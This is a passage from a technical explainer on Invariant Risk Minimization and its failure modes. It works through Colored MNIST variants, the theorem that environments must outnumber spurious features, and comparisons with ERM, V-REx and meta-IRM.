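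Choe and colleagues tested this by giving the two training environments different amounts of label noise, with the average fixed at 25%, while keeping the colour flip rates at 0.1 and 0.2. IRMv1 scored 66.2% in the reversed environment when the label noise was equal and 70.4% when it differed by 5 percentage points. When it differed by 10 points, the same as the gap between the colour flip rates, the score fell to about 50%. Larger differences lowered it towards ERM's score, as the network came to rely on colour.

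If label noise is 20% in one environment and 30% in the other, the shape rule with outputs ±1.10 has derivatives of 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.80) = −0.055 and 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.70) = +0.055, so it no longer escapes the penalty. When the accuracy of both features varies between environments, IRMv1 favours the one that varies less, whether or not it is the one we want to keep.

Choe and colleagues suggest that at the 50% point the network either discards both features or gives them equal weight. The first explanation fits slightly better. Shape and colour agree on 30% of the test images, but they are both right on only 7.5% of all test images. They disagree on the other 70%, where a network that weighs them equally would have to guess. Its expected accuracy would be 7.5% + 35% = 42.5%, whereas a network that discards both would score 50%.

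### What if the image reveals the environment?

The colour rule incurs a penalty because it must use the same confidence in both environments. Suppose each Colored MNIST image had a mark in the corner identifying its environment. A model could then use a different confidence in each, outputting ±2.20 where colour is right 90% of the time and ±1.39 where it is right 80% of the time. Both derivatives would be zero, and the average loss would be 0.413, lower than the colour rule's 0.423.

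The ideal IRM problem has the same loophole. Its constraint compares the expected label only at values of the representation that occur in both environments, and a representation that includes the mark has no such values. Colored MNIST avoids this loophole because its training environments look so similar. Even the best guess of an image's environment from its shape and colour is right only 52.5% of the time.

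Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a harder dataset, CMNIST+, to exploit this loophole. It has 25% label noise, two training environments and one spurious feature, but the feature has three values:

- In the first training environment, 90% of the labels are 1. Images labelled 1 are mostly green, and images labelled 0 are mostly red.
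- In the second, 10% of the labels are 1. Images labelled 1 are mostly blue, and images labelled 0 are mostly red.
- In the test environment, the labels are balanced. Of the images labelled 1, 80% are red. Of those labelled 0, 40% are green, 40% are blue and 20% are red.

"Mostly" means a share ρ, and the other two colours split the rest equally. A green digit is now more likely to come from the first environment, and so more likely to have label 1. At ρ = 0.9, a model that uses colour to guess the environment and then predicts that environment's more common label is right 88.3% of the time in training but 35% at test. Predicting 0 for red and 1 for the other colours is right 92.5% of the time in training and 20% at test.

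Guo and colleagues trained convolutional networks and measured their accuracy in the test environment:

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM plus matching within each class | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Network trained and tested on grey images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

IRM still beats ERM by a wide margin, but at ρ = 0.9 it does no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues also built datasets between Colored MNIST and CMNIST+, and IRM's accuracy fell gradually as the data approached CMNIST+. They selected models by loss on held-out training data, which favours models that use colour, so the scores are not comparable with the original 66.9%.

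Their explanation is that the networks learned to represent the environment. The third row gives this some support. The matching, a form of conditional domain adaptation, makes the environment harder to recognise. It helps considerably at ρ = 0.8 but not at all at ρ = 0.9. Just balancing the labels within each environment did not help IRM.

Guo and colleagues describe the relation between shape and label as invariant, but they assign images to environments according to the noisy label. By Bayes' rule, a digit from the group for label 1 has that label 96% of the time in the first environment and 25% of the time in the second. A classifier that uses only shape therefore violates the ideal IRM constraint. It still passes IRMv1's weaker test, because it is right 75% of the time in each environment and the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is zero.

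Colour alone can pass that test too. At ρ = 0.9, let a rule output 3.51 for green, 0.99 for blue and −2.28 for red. Each colour contributes to the derivative its share of the images, times its output, times the difference between the implied and actual probability of label 1:

| Environment | Green | Blue | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.0655 | −0.0085 | +0.0740 | 0.000 |
| Second | +0.1529 | +0.0083 | −0.1610 | 0.000 |

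The rule is underconfident on green and blue images and overconfident on red ones in the first environment, and the reverse in the second. IRMv1 sums these errors within each environment before squaring, so they cancel. The rule's average loss is 0.258, compared with 0.562 for the shape rule, so with unlimited data it has a lower IRMv1 objective than the shape rule at any λ. A model can avoid the penalty here without identifying the environment, because its three outputs, one per colour, are enough to satisfy the two equations that the two environments impose.

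## Why must there be more environments than spurious features?

The counting argument that explains why a colour rule can avoid the penalty in CMNIST+ also applies to several spurious features. A linear model has a coefficient for each of the k spurious features but must satisfy only one equation for each of the E training environments. If E is no larger than k, some combination of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in every training environment, so IRM does not exclude it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves this for Gaussian data.

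### The Gaussian model

Each environment e produces its data in four steps:

1. The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
2. The invariant features are Gaussian, with mean y·m and variance s² in every environment.
3. The k spurious features are Gaussian, with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ². Both μₑ and σₑ² depend on the environment.
4. A function f mixes all the features into the input x, which is all that the model receives.

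The vectors m and μₑ have one entry per feature, and the noise is independent across features. The function f must map different sets of features to different values of x. In the linear case, f and the representation Φ are both matrices. Φ can then undo the mixing, so we can reason as if the model received the features directly. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from every environment.

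The proof depends on the log-odds of the label given a Gaussian feature. Suppose the labels y = ±1 are balanced and, given y, a feature z is Gaussian with mean y·a and variance v. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of y = +1 given z are (2a/v)·z. The best weight on z therefore depends only on a/v, so it stays the same if the mean and variance change by the same factor between environments. If several features are independent given the label, their log-odds add.

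### The threshold

Call a predictor feasible if it satisfies IRM's constraint in every training environment, whether or not it would do so in a new one. Theorem 5.1 has two parts, both for a linear f and a linear Φ:

- **E > k.** Under two conditions on the means and variances, every feasible predictor that uses its input at all relies only on invariant features.
- **E ≤ k.** If the training environments' spurious means are linearly independent, there is a feasible predictor that uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

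Since IRM selects the feasible predictor with the lowest training loss, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that it finds the best invariant predictor if and only if the number of environments, E, exceeds the number of spurious features, k. Two environments can therefore be enough for one spurious feature, such as colour, but not for two, such as colour and a patch.

Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real data to have far more spurious features than environments. In a talk on their paper, they said that having more environments than spurious features (E > k) seems unachievable in practice.

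### An example with two environments

Let the labels be balanced and all variances equal 1. One feature, z₀, is invariant and has mean 1 for positive labels. Two features, z₁ and z₂, are spurious and have means (1, 0.5) in the first environment and (0.5, 1) in the second.

Each spurious feature is easy to recognise on its own because its best weight changes between environments. The best weight on z₁ is 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and for z₂ it is the other way round. But suppose the model's only input is the projection p·z = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, where p = (1, 1)/√2. In both environments, this projection has variance 1 and a mean of 1.5/√2 = 1.06 for positive labels, so the best weight on it is 2.12 in each.

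A representation that keeps z₀ and p·z therefore has the same best classifier in both environments, with log-odds

2·z₀ + 2.12·(p·z) = 2·z₀ + 1.5·z₁ + 1.5·z₂.

The expected label given these two features is also the same in both environments, so the rule meets IRM's full constraint as well as IRMv1's weaker one. With z₀ alone, accuracy is 84%. Adding p·z raises it to about 93%, so IRM selects the rule that uses both.

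In a new environment with spurious means (−1, −1), the same rule is right only 37% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of three rules. The third column is for an environment used below.

| Features used | Means (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1) | Means (1.5, −0.5) | Means (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant only (z₀) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Spurious direction only (p·z) | 85.6% | 76.0% | 7.9% |
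| Both | 92.8% | 88.5% | 36.6% |

In this example, IRM returns the same linear rule that ERM learns. Swapping z₁ and z₂ turns each training environment into the other, so the pooled loss stays the same. Because the loss is also convex, ERM gives the two features equal weights, and the best rule with equal weights is the one above. That rule has zero invariance penalty, so raising λ doesn't change the solution.

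### The proof for E = k

The general proof looks for a direction like p. When the variances differ between environments, the direction must satisfy

p·μₑ = c·σₑ² for every training environment e,

with the same number c throughout. The feature p·z then has mean c·σₑ² and variance σₑ² if p has length 1, so the best weight on it is 2c everywhere.

With E = k, these are k linear equations in the k entries of p, and they have a solution because the means are linearly independent. We can solve them with c = 1 and then rescale p to length 1, which fixes c. The representation keeps all the invariant features and adds p·z. This new feature carries information about the label, and the classifier uses it correctly in every training environment, so the loss falls.

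With fewer environments than k, there are fewer equations, so they have many solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues choose the one with the largest c, meaning the strongest signal. Their representation can also keep any direction at right angles to all the training means, because such directions contain only noise in training and their best weight is zero in every environment. The representation in Theorem 5.1 therefore keeps k + 1 − E spurious dimensions, although the classifier uses only one.

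The proof assumes that the noise has the same variance for every spurious feature. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allowed the noise in each environment to have almost any covariance matrix Σₑ and found that IRM can still fail when E ≤ k. A rule that uses only spurious features and outputs the log-odds 2u·z has the right scale in environment e when uᵀΣₑu = u·μₑ, which is the equation of an ellipsoid through the origin.

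In the example above, the ellipsoids are two circles:

- u₁² + u₂² = u₁ + 0.5u₂
- u₁² + u₂² = 0.5u₁ + u₂

They cross at the origin, which represents the rule that ignores its input, and again at (0.75, 0.75), which gives the weights of 1.5 found earlier. Chen and colleagues prove that k such surfaces in k dimensions generally meet at an even number of points. Since the origin is one of these points, there must be at least one other.

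### What a third environment does

Suppose we add a third training environment with spurious means (1.5, −0.5). The mean of p·z is 0.71 there and 1.06 in the other two. The best weight is then 1.41 in the new environment but 2.12 in the others, so the constraint rules out p.

No other direction can replace it. When all the variances are equal, a direction u is invariant only if u·μₑ is the same in every environment. The first two environments require u₁ + 0.5u₂ = 0.5u₁ + u₂, so u₁ = u₂. The third then requires u₁ = 1.5u₁, so both weights are zero. IRM can therefore no longer use the spurious features, though ERM still could.

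The third environment rules out p because its mean lies off the line through the other two. If its mean had been (1.5, 0), it would have satisfied z₁ + z₂ = 1.5 like the others and would not have ruled out p. Adding more environments on that line would not help, however many there were.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a regression model in which the spurious features equal the target times a vector μₑ, which varies by environment, plus noise with the same distribution in every environment. Apart from exceptional coincidences, invariance identifies the right features if the differences between the environments' μₑ span all k spurious dimensions. Spanning them takes at least k + 1 environments, because E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences.

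Their condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a structured way. For example, if a hundred background features always shift together in fixed proportions, they behave like a single spurious feature. The number of environments needed depends on how many independent directions the spurious signal can vary in, which may be much smaller than the number of features.

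Any distance from the line is enough with unlimited data, but with limited data the size of that distance matters. As long as the environments differ in every spurious direction, the number of examples required in Zhou and colleagues' model grows with the inverse square of the separation between environments, so halving the separation quadruples the data needed.

### Is k + 1 always enough?

The E > k part of Theorem 5.1 needs two conditions. The first is that the means lie in general position, meaning that no mean is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. Three means in a plane meet this condition when they do not lie on a line.

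The second condition concerns the variances. Whenever one environment's mean is a weighted sum of the others, Rosenfeld and colleagues compute the ratio

(σₐ² − Σᵢ αᵢσᵢ²) / (1 − Σᵢ αᵢ),

where a is that environment and the αᵢ are the weights. At least two environments must have different ratios. They describe this as a mild requirement that almost all sets of environments meet.

The condition fails when all variances are equal, because every ratio then equals the common variance. This doesn't matter in the example above, where the means alone rule out every spurious direction. But the condition also fails whenever E is exactly k + 1. The means then satisfy only one linear relation, up to scaling, and solving it for different environments always gives the same ratio. A small example shows that the failure can matter in this case.

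Take one spurious feature z and two environments, so that E = k + 1. Let z have mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2.5 and variance 2 in the second. The invariant feature z₀ again has mean 1 and variance 1. Now consider the rule with log-odds 3·z₀ + z:

| Environment | Mean of output for y = +1 | Variance of output | Accuracy | Accuracy if z reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 10 | 94% | 62% |
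| Second | 5.5 | 11 | 95% | 56% |

Gaussian outputs are correct log-odds when their variance is twice their mean, which is true in both rows. The rule is therefore feasible, and IRM selects it over the invariant rule, which is right 84% of the time. The selected rule gives z₀ more than its proper weight of 2, which compensates for the changes in z.

When the variances are equal, k + 1 environments in general position are enough, but when they are unequal, Theorem 5.1 gives a guarantee only for k + 2 or more. The negative result holds in either case, since k environments are too few.

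The need for an extra environment is specific to IRM's constraint. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) compare the environments' class means directly in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, and prove that k + 1 environments are enough for their method without any condition on the variances.

### A test with six spurious features

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. At test time, they reversed the means of the spurious features.

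With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM on the reversed data. With more than six, its accuracy rose sharply and approached that of the best invariant predictor. Over five runs, IRM occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect this happens because the misleading solution is a single point when E = k, which an optimiser can easily miss.

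The result supports the theorem, but IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the experimenters tuned λ and the learning rate carefully. They searched for one combination of settings that gave reasonable results in all five runs, so the experiment shows what IRM can do under favourable settings.

### Spurious features alone can win

Theorem 5.1 does not establish how much the IRM solution relies on spurious features, and a slight reliance would do little harm in new environments. Theorem 5.3 shows that the reliance can be heavy. When E ≤ k and the means are linearly independent, there is a feasible predictor that ignores the invariant features and can make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor.

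For balanced labels, this happens in every environment where

c·σₑ > |m|/s.

The left side is the strength of the signal along p relative to the noise, and the right side is the strength of the combined invariant signal. If the labels are unbalanced, both signals must also be strong enough compared with the imbalance. In the two-environment example, the left side is 1.06 and the right side is 1, so a classifier that uses only the spurious direction is right 86% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses only the invariant feature. When the means become (−1, −1), the spurious classifier's accuracy falls to 8%.

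Rosenfeld and colleagues drew environments at random to see how often the condition holds, and calculated the strength of the spurious direction. With unit variances, it was close to √(k − E), which they compared with √d, a typical strength for d invariant features. By this estimate, the spurious direction stays stronger until E reaches about k − d. With 100 spurious and 10 invariant features, the invariant features would become the better choice only at about 90 environments. Even then, a rule that combines them with the spurious direction would score better on IRM's objective until E exceeds k.

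### The earlier sufficient condition

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a condition under which invariance in the training environments guarantees invariance in all others. It applies to linear regression, and the data need not be Gaussian. If the input has d dimensions and Φ has rank r, they require about

d − r + d/r

training environments in linear general position. This last requirement is a statement about diversity. For every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one per environment, must span more than d − r dimensions, where ε is the noise in the target. Each new environment then removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions.

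Arjovsky and colleagues prove that almost all sets of matrices E[XXᵀ] satisfy the requirement. Two random halves of the same dataset do not, because both follow the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can produce diverse environments, but it may also destroy the invariance we hope to find.

In the example with one invariant and two spurious features, d = 3 and the right representation has rank 1. The formula gives 3 − 1 + 3 = 5 environments, but by the argument above, three are enough. The gap grows when the input has many more dimensions than underlying features. A Colored MNIST image has 14 × 14 × 2 = 392 input values, so for a representation of rank 1 the formula gives 783.

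The formula does not strictly apply to Colored MNIST, which is not linear. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments. A higher-rank representation also needs fewer environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues raise two further objections to the earlier theorem. It depends on the rank of Φ, which the IRM objective does not control, and it gives only a sufficient number of environments, so it leaves open what happens with fewer. Their Theorem 5.1 replaces the input dimension with the number of spurious features and shows that IRM can fail when the environments do not outnumber those features.

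### Does the count carry over to nonlinear models?

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would also remove one degree of freedom when the representation is nonlinear, but they could not find a suitable version of general position and left the problem open. Rosenfeld and colleagues answered it negatively with Theorem 6.1, which allows any representation Φ and any mixing function f that keeps different features distinct. In the theorem's simplest version, all the spurious variances are 1.

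The proof constructs a predictor that behaves well wherever there is training data and badly elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around μₑ and another around −μₑ for each training environment. Make the radius √(εk), with ε slightly larger than 1. In high dimensions, Gaussian points lie at a distance of about √k from their mean, so the balls contain nearly all the training data.
2. If an example's spurious features fall inside a ball, let Φ output the invariant features and replace the spurious ones with zeros.
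3. If they fall outside all the balls, let Φ output every feature.
4. Use the classifier that ERM would learn from all the features.

This predictor is identical to the best invariant predictor inside the balls and to ERM outside them. For ε between 1 and 2, the share of training data outside the balls is at most exp(−k(ε − 1)²/8). With k = 100 and ε = 2, this bound is about four examples in a million. The invariance penalty is tiny because it is roughly proportional to the square of this share. The training loss is slightly lower than the invariant predictor's because ERM does better on the few points outside the balls.

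Now suppose the spurious mean in a new environment is somewhat more than a ball's radius away from every training mean. Nearly all the new examples then fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction. This error bound assumes that ERM's weights on the spurious features are reasonably predictive in each training environment.

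Collecting a few more environments than k does not solve this problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM needs training environments that nearly cover the space of possible environments, and that ERM would do just as well in that case.

The theorem needs many spurious dimensions, because with k = 2 and ε = 2 its bound on the share outside the balls is 78%, which is too high to be useful. It also proves only that a bad near-optimal predictor exists. To find it, a network trained by gradient descent would have to learn the boundaries of balls that contain almost all the training examples, and the theorem gives no reason to think that it would. In their talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest limiting the complexity of Φ as one possible solution.

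Kamath and colleagues reply that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise the training environments. They also cite Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), who argue in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap considerably.

Colored MNIST supports this reply. Every combination of digit and colour in the reversed test environment also occurs in training, only in different proportions, so there is no region outside the training data where a predictor could switch to using colour. ERM still fails because the training environments include every kind of image but not the reversed correlation. IRM can therefore be useful when the inputs overlap and the correlations change, a case that Theorem 6.1 does not address.

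Ahuja and colleagues also prove a positive result for some nonlinear models. If polynomials of degree p generate the data and the input has n dimensions, IRM comes close to the invariant predictor given enough data and on the order of nᵖ environments. ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. However, the guarantee for IRM can require many environments, since nᵖ is 10,000 with 100 input dimensions and degree 2.

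The linear threshold applies even when the training data overlap. In the two-environment example, the spurious means are only 0.71 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the overlap is heavy, but IRM still keeps the spurious direction.

### Why V-REx and similar methods fail too

When all the variances are equal, V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, also fails to exclude the direction p. The feature p·z has the same mean and variance for each label in every training environment, so any classifier built on it and the invariant features has the same loss in each. The V-REx penalty is therefore zero, and the classifier that combines p·z with the invariant features has a lower loss than the invariant classifier, however large the penalty's weight.

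When the variances differ, a direction that equalises the best weights across environments generally does not equalise the losses. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore choose a different direction, with p·μₑ = c·σₑ, which gives every environment the same signal-to-noise ratio and therefore the same error rate. If V-REx measures risk by error rate and the labels are balanced, this purely spurious predictor has a lower V-REx objective than the invariant one whenever c > |m|/s. In simulations, this happened about as often as the corresponding failure of IRM.

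The nonlinear construction also works against V-REx. The predictor differs from the best invariant predictor on at most a fraction q of the training data, so its error rates in the training environments differ by at most q and their variance is at most q²/4. Other methods fail because their penalties are zero whenever a predictor satisfies IRM's constraint.

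## What happens on Colored MNIST when more spurious features are added?

IRMv1 can discard colour on the original Colored MNIST, but it fails when each image also has a corner patch that predicts the label about as well as colour does. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) reports that IRMv1 scored 13.4% in the reversed environment with this patch added, far below guessing.

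### The colour-and-patch experiment

Bae and colleagues kept the original recipe, including the 25% label noise, and gave each image a patch code. The code copies the final label and then flips with probability q. If the code is 0, the image gets a 3 × 3 patch in the top left corner, and if it is 1, a 2 × 2 patch in the bottom right corner. Colour and patch are independent given the label. The two training environments swap their flip rates:

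| Environment | Colour flip rate p | Patch flip rate q |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second training environment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reversed test environment | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Bae and colleagues ran ten trials per method. They compared IRMv1 and V-REx with their own method, meta-IRM, which updates the network on one environment and measures the result on another. Besides the reversed environment, they used two test environments in which both flip rates were 0.1 or both were 0.2. The test accuracies were:

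| Method | p = q = 0.1 | p = q = 0.2 | p = q = 0.9 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 86.4 ± 0.3 | 13.4 ± 0.3 |
| V-REx | 93.6 ± 0.4 | 86.3 ± 0.3 | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| meta-IRM | 58.1 ± 3.1 | 56.8 ± 2.9 | 54.5 ± 4.0 |
| Perfect shape-only model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The experiment has two spurious features, colour and patch, and two training environments (E = k = 2), although Bae and colleagues present it as a case with more spurious features than environments. Two environments is already below the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues proved for linear models. But their theorem assumes Gaussian features, while colour and patch have two values each and the network is nonlinear, so the failure needs a separate explanation.

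The patch is not unusually hard to discard. Bae and colleagues took the idea from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020), which put patches of noise on pictures of clothing instead of colouring them. With the patch as the only spurious feature, IRM scored 63.9% at test and ERM scored 20.1%. The IRM result varied by about 11 points between runs, and its training accuracy was only 52.6%, so part of the test score may come from using the patch in reverse, but IRM did not simply follow the patch.

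### Why IRMv1 keeps both features

Using colour alone would incur a penalty, because the correct log-odds for it are 2.20 in one environment and 1.39 in the other. The same is true of the patch, with the environments swapped. When colour and patch indicate the same label, their log-odds add to 3.58 in both environments.

Suppose a model looks only at how many of the two features point to label 1, without regard to which ones. The count is 0, 1 or 2, and its relation to the label is the same in both environments:

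- Both features are right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of images.
- Both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.
- They disagree in the remaining 26%.

The digit's shape also has the same relation to the label in both environments, so any rule that uses only the shape and the count behaves identically in them.

ERM's best rule is of this kind. In the pooled data, images in which only colour is right are exactly as common as images in which only the patch is right. When the two disagree, they give no evidence about the label, and ERM follows the digit. When they agree, their combined log-odds of 3.58 outweigh the digit's 1.10. The rule sorts images into three cases:

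| Case | ERM follows | Share of training images | Accuracy in training | Share of reversed test images | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, patch and digit all agree | all three | 54.5% | 99.1% | 21% | 3.6% |
| Colour and patch agree, digit differs | colour and patch | 19.5% | 92.3% | 61% | 0.4% |
| Colour and patch disagree | digit | 26% | 75% | 18% | 75% |

The values in the training columns hold for each environment separately. The expected label given the rule's output is therefore the same in both environments, so the rule meets the full IRM constraint as well as IRMv1's weaker one. Its loss is also the same in both, so the V-REx penalty is zero. No other predictor has a lower pooled loss, so raising the weight of either penalty cannot change the solution. The rule's average loss is 0.228, compared with 0.562 for the shape rule.

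This is the binary version of the Gaussian example with spurious means (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), where summing the two features also hid the difference between the environments. Zhou and colleagues include a milder version of this problem in their synthetic tests. They place 4 invariant features among 16 "confusers" whose statistics look partly invariant across four environments.

### Checking the derivation against the scores

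The rule is right whenever colour and patch are both right, and in 75% of the cases where they disagree. With both flip rates at 0.1, that gives 81% + 0.75 × 18% = 94.5%. The other two test environments follow in the same way:

| Test accuracy | p = q = 0.1 | p = q = 0.2 | p = q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM rule, reading every digit correctly | 94.5% | 88.0% | 14.5% |
| ERM rule, reading digits as well as a grey-image network | 94.1% | 87.4% | 14.1% |
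| IRMv1, measured | 93.5% | 86.4% | 13.4% |

The second row replaces 75% with 73%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on grey images. The measured scores are then at most one point below the calculated ones. A rule that used only colour would score 90%, 80% and 10%, so the networks must also have been using the digit.

IRMv1's scores at the three flip rates also determine its accuracy on each of the three kinds of image, because each rate mixes those kinds in different proportions. Solving the resulting three equations gives an accuracy of about 100% when colour and patch are both right, 71% when they disagree and 0% when both are wrong. The trained networks thus behaved almost exactly as the ERM rule would, even with the invariance penalty switched on.

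The calculation explains the failure, but the design is a special case. Swapping the flip rates makes the two environments exact mirror images, which completely hides the spurious features. Bae and colleagues did not add a third environment, so their experiment shows that IRMv1 fails at E = k = 2 but not that it recovers when E exceeds k.

### What if only one feature reverses?

In Bae and colleagues' test, the colour and the patch reverse together. If the colour reversed but the patch stayed reliable, with flip rates of 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for the patch, the two would disagree on 82% of images. The ERM rule would then follow the digit on most images and score 70.5%, not far below the 75% of a perfect shape-only model. On ordinary Colored MNIST, which has no patch to offset the colour, ERM scores below 20%.

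*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this effect in a linear model with one reliable feature and several shortcuts, all independent given the label. With unlimited data, logistic regression weights each feature by its log-odds and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. Models fitted to 100,000 examples disagreed with this rule in only 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons, always where the sum was close to zero. Pooling the two environments of the patch experiment makes colour and patch very slightly dependent given the label, but the rule still gives the same predictions.

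In Alavi's model, removing one shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group of images, but it can harm other groups. For example, if an image has the wrong colour, the right patch and a digit that matches its label, the digit (1.10) and the patch (1.73) together outweigh the colour (1.73), but the digit alone would not. Editing the training images so that the patch no longer predicted the label would therefore make ERM start to misclassify such images. Alavi trained image networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four shortcuts, including a corner patch and a colour tint, and the gains and losses in accuracy had the predicted signs.

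The same edit should have the opposite effect on IRMv1. Neutralising the patch would leave colour as the only spurious feature, and two environments are enough to expose it.

### What does meta-IRM's 54.5% mean?

Meta-IRM's accuracy falls by less than 4 points between flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 80 points for IRMv1. Working backwards as before gives an accuracy of about 60% when colour and patch are both right, 51% when they disagree and 55% when both are wrong. These figures are rough because the scores vary by 3 to 4 points between trials, but they show that Meta-IRM relies little on either spurious feature.

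Meta-IRM's scores show little use of the digit either. A network that ignored colour and patch and scored 54.5% would put only 59% of the digits in the right group. Meta-IRM's 70.4% on ordinary Colored MNIST corresponds to 91% of digits in the right group. Bae and colleagues call the new result slightly degraded, but it is 20 points below the ceiling and less than 5 above guessing. Meta-IRM beats IRMv1 by 41 points in the reversed environment, but random guessing would beat IRMv1 by almost 37.

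In this design, the ideal IRM solution is the ERM rule, which scores 14.5% in the reversed environment. A method that solved the IRM problem perfectly would therefore do about as badly as IRMv1. Bae and colleagues present meta-IRM as a closer approximation to the ideal IRM problem than IRMv1, but at the population level that cannot explain its result. Meta-IRM must have found a different solution for some other reason.

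The stopping rule is one possible cause. Meta-IRM stops training when the standard deviation of the validation losses across the training environments drops below a threshold. A network that has learned very little has nearly the same loss in both environments, so training may have stopped too early. This would be consistent with an accuracy close to 50%, though the ERM rule also has equal losses and would meet the same threshold.

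The training updates may also matter. Training on the first environment shifts weight from the patch to colour, and training on the second does the reverse. Meta-IRM can detect this conflict because it measures how an update on one environment affects the loss on the other. IRM's constraint misses it because the constraint depends only on the finished rule's output, in which the two features are interchangeable. Bae and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately only on ordinary Colored MNIST, so the cause of the 54.5% is still unclear.

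### Do ten colours count as one spurious feature?

Choe and colleagues extended Colored MNIST to 5 and 10 classes, with a separate colour and input channel for each class. In the 10-class version every digit is its own class. Each image gets the colour of its class with probability 1 − p and a different colour otherwise. Bae and colleagues later ran meta-IRM on the same tasks. The accuracies in the reversed environment were:

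| Classes | ERM | IRMv1 | meta-IRM | ERM on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6% | 67.6% | 70.4% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 39.2% | 58.6% | 73.4% | 71.9% |

Two environments would be far too few for the 10-class task if each colour counted as a spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues count dimensions instead of colours, but a colour coded in ten channels still takes up several dimensions. Even so, IRMv1 beats ERM by about 20 points on this task.

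The way colour varies between environments explains this. Divide the images of an environment into those with the right colour and those with a wrong one. The flip rate changes only the proportions of the two groups, so each derivative in IRMv1's penalty has the form

(1 − p)·(its average over right colours) + p·(its average over wrong colours).

This is a straight line in the flip rate p, so if it is zero at two flip rates, such as 0.1 and 0.2, it is zero at all of them, including 0.9. Rescaling a predictor that has zero penalty in training therefore cannot improve it in the reversed environment either. A confident colour rule fails this test because it would be wrong 90% of the time there, so smaller outputs would improve it. The argument holds for any number of colours, as long as one flip rate governs them all.

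With colour and patch there are four groups of images: both features right, only colour right, only the patch right, and both wrong. A zero derivative in two environments no longer guarantees a zero derivative at all combinations of flip rates. By the same argument, zero derivatives in four suitably different environments would be enough, one more than the three needed in the simplest Gaussian case.

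The straight-line argument also does not apply to the three colours of CMNIST+, the harder dataset of Guo and colleagues. Green was tied to label 1 in one environment and blue in the other, so the environments differed in more than one flip rate. As in the Gaussian case, the result depends on how many independent ways the spurious signal can vary, and a feature with many values may vary in only one.

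*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) also uses a single-rate design. It describes two 5-class tasks, one with even digits and one with odd digits, in which a wrong colour is equally likely to be any of the other four. The training environments again differ only in the probability that colour matches the label, which is 0.8 or 0.9.

Results on text support counting such a feature once. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* includes a task with four classes of news article, each linked to its own inserted word. The word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never at test. ERM scored 41.7% and IRMv1 79.8%. IRMv1 beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, each with two training environments.

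IRMv1's decline from 67.6% to 58.6% on coloured digits therefore needs an explanation other than a shortage of environments. Its training accuracy rose from 71.4% with two classes to 83.4% with ten, well above the 75% available from shape, which suggests that the network kept using colour. Choe and colleagues propose that with several classes, the penalty may not properly weigh the squared derivatives it sums, one per class. Another possible reason, which they consider less likely, is that the derivatives are measured with every class's multiplier fixed at 1. The first layer of the network also grows with the number of colours, and each class has fewer examples.

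ERM can score higher with more classes without learning to ignore colour in general. According to Bae and colleagues, the label noise in these tasks moves an image to the next class, so a digit can only have its own label or the next one. If the colour belongs to neither class, it must be wrong, and a network can learn to disregard it. This never happens in the two-class task. IRMv1's score falls only from 67.6% to 58.6% as classes are added, but because ERM's score rises, IRMv1's lead shrinks from 48 points to 19.

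### Other tests with several shortcuts

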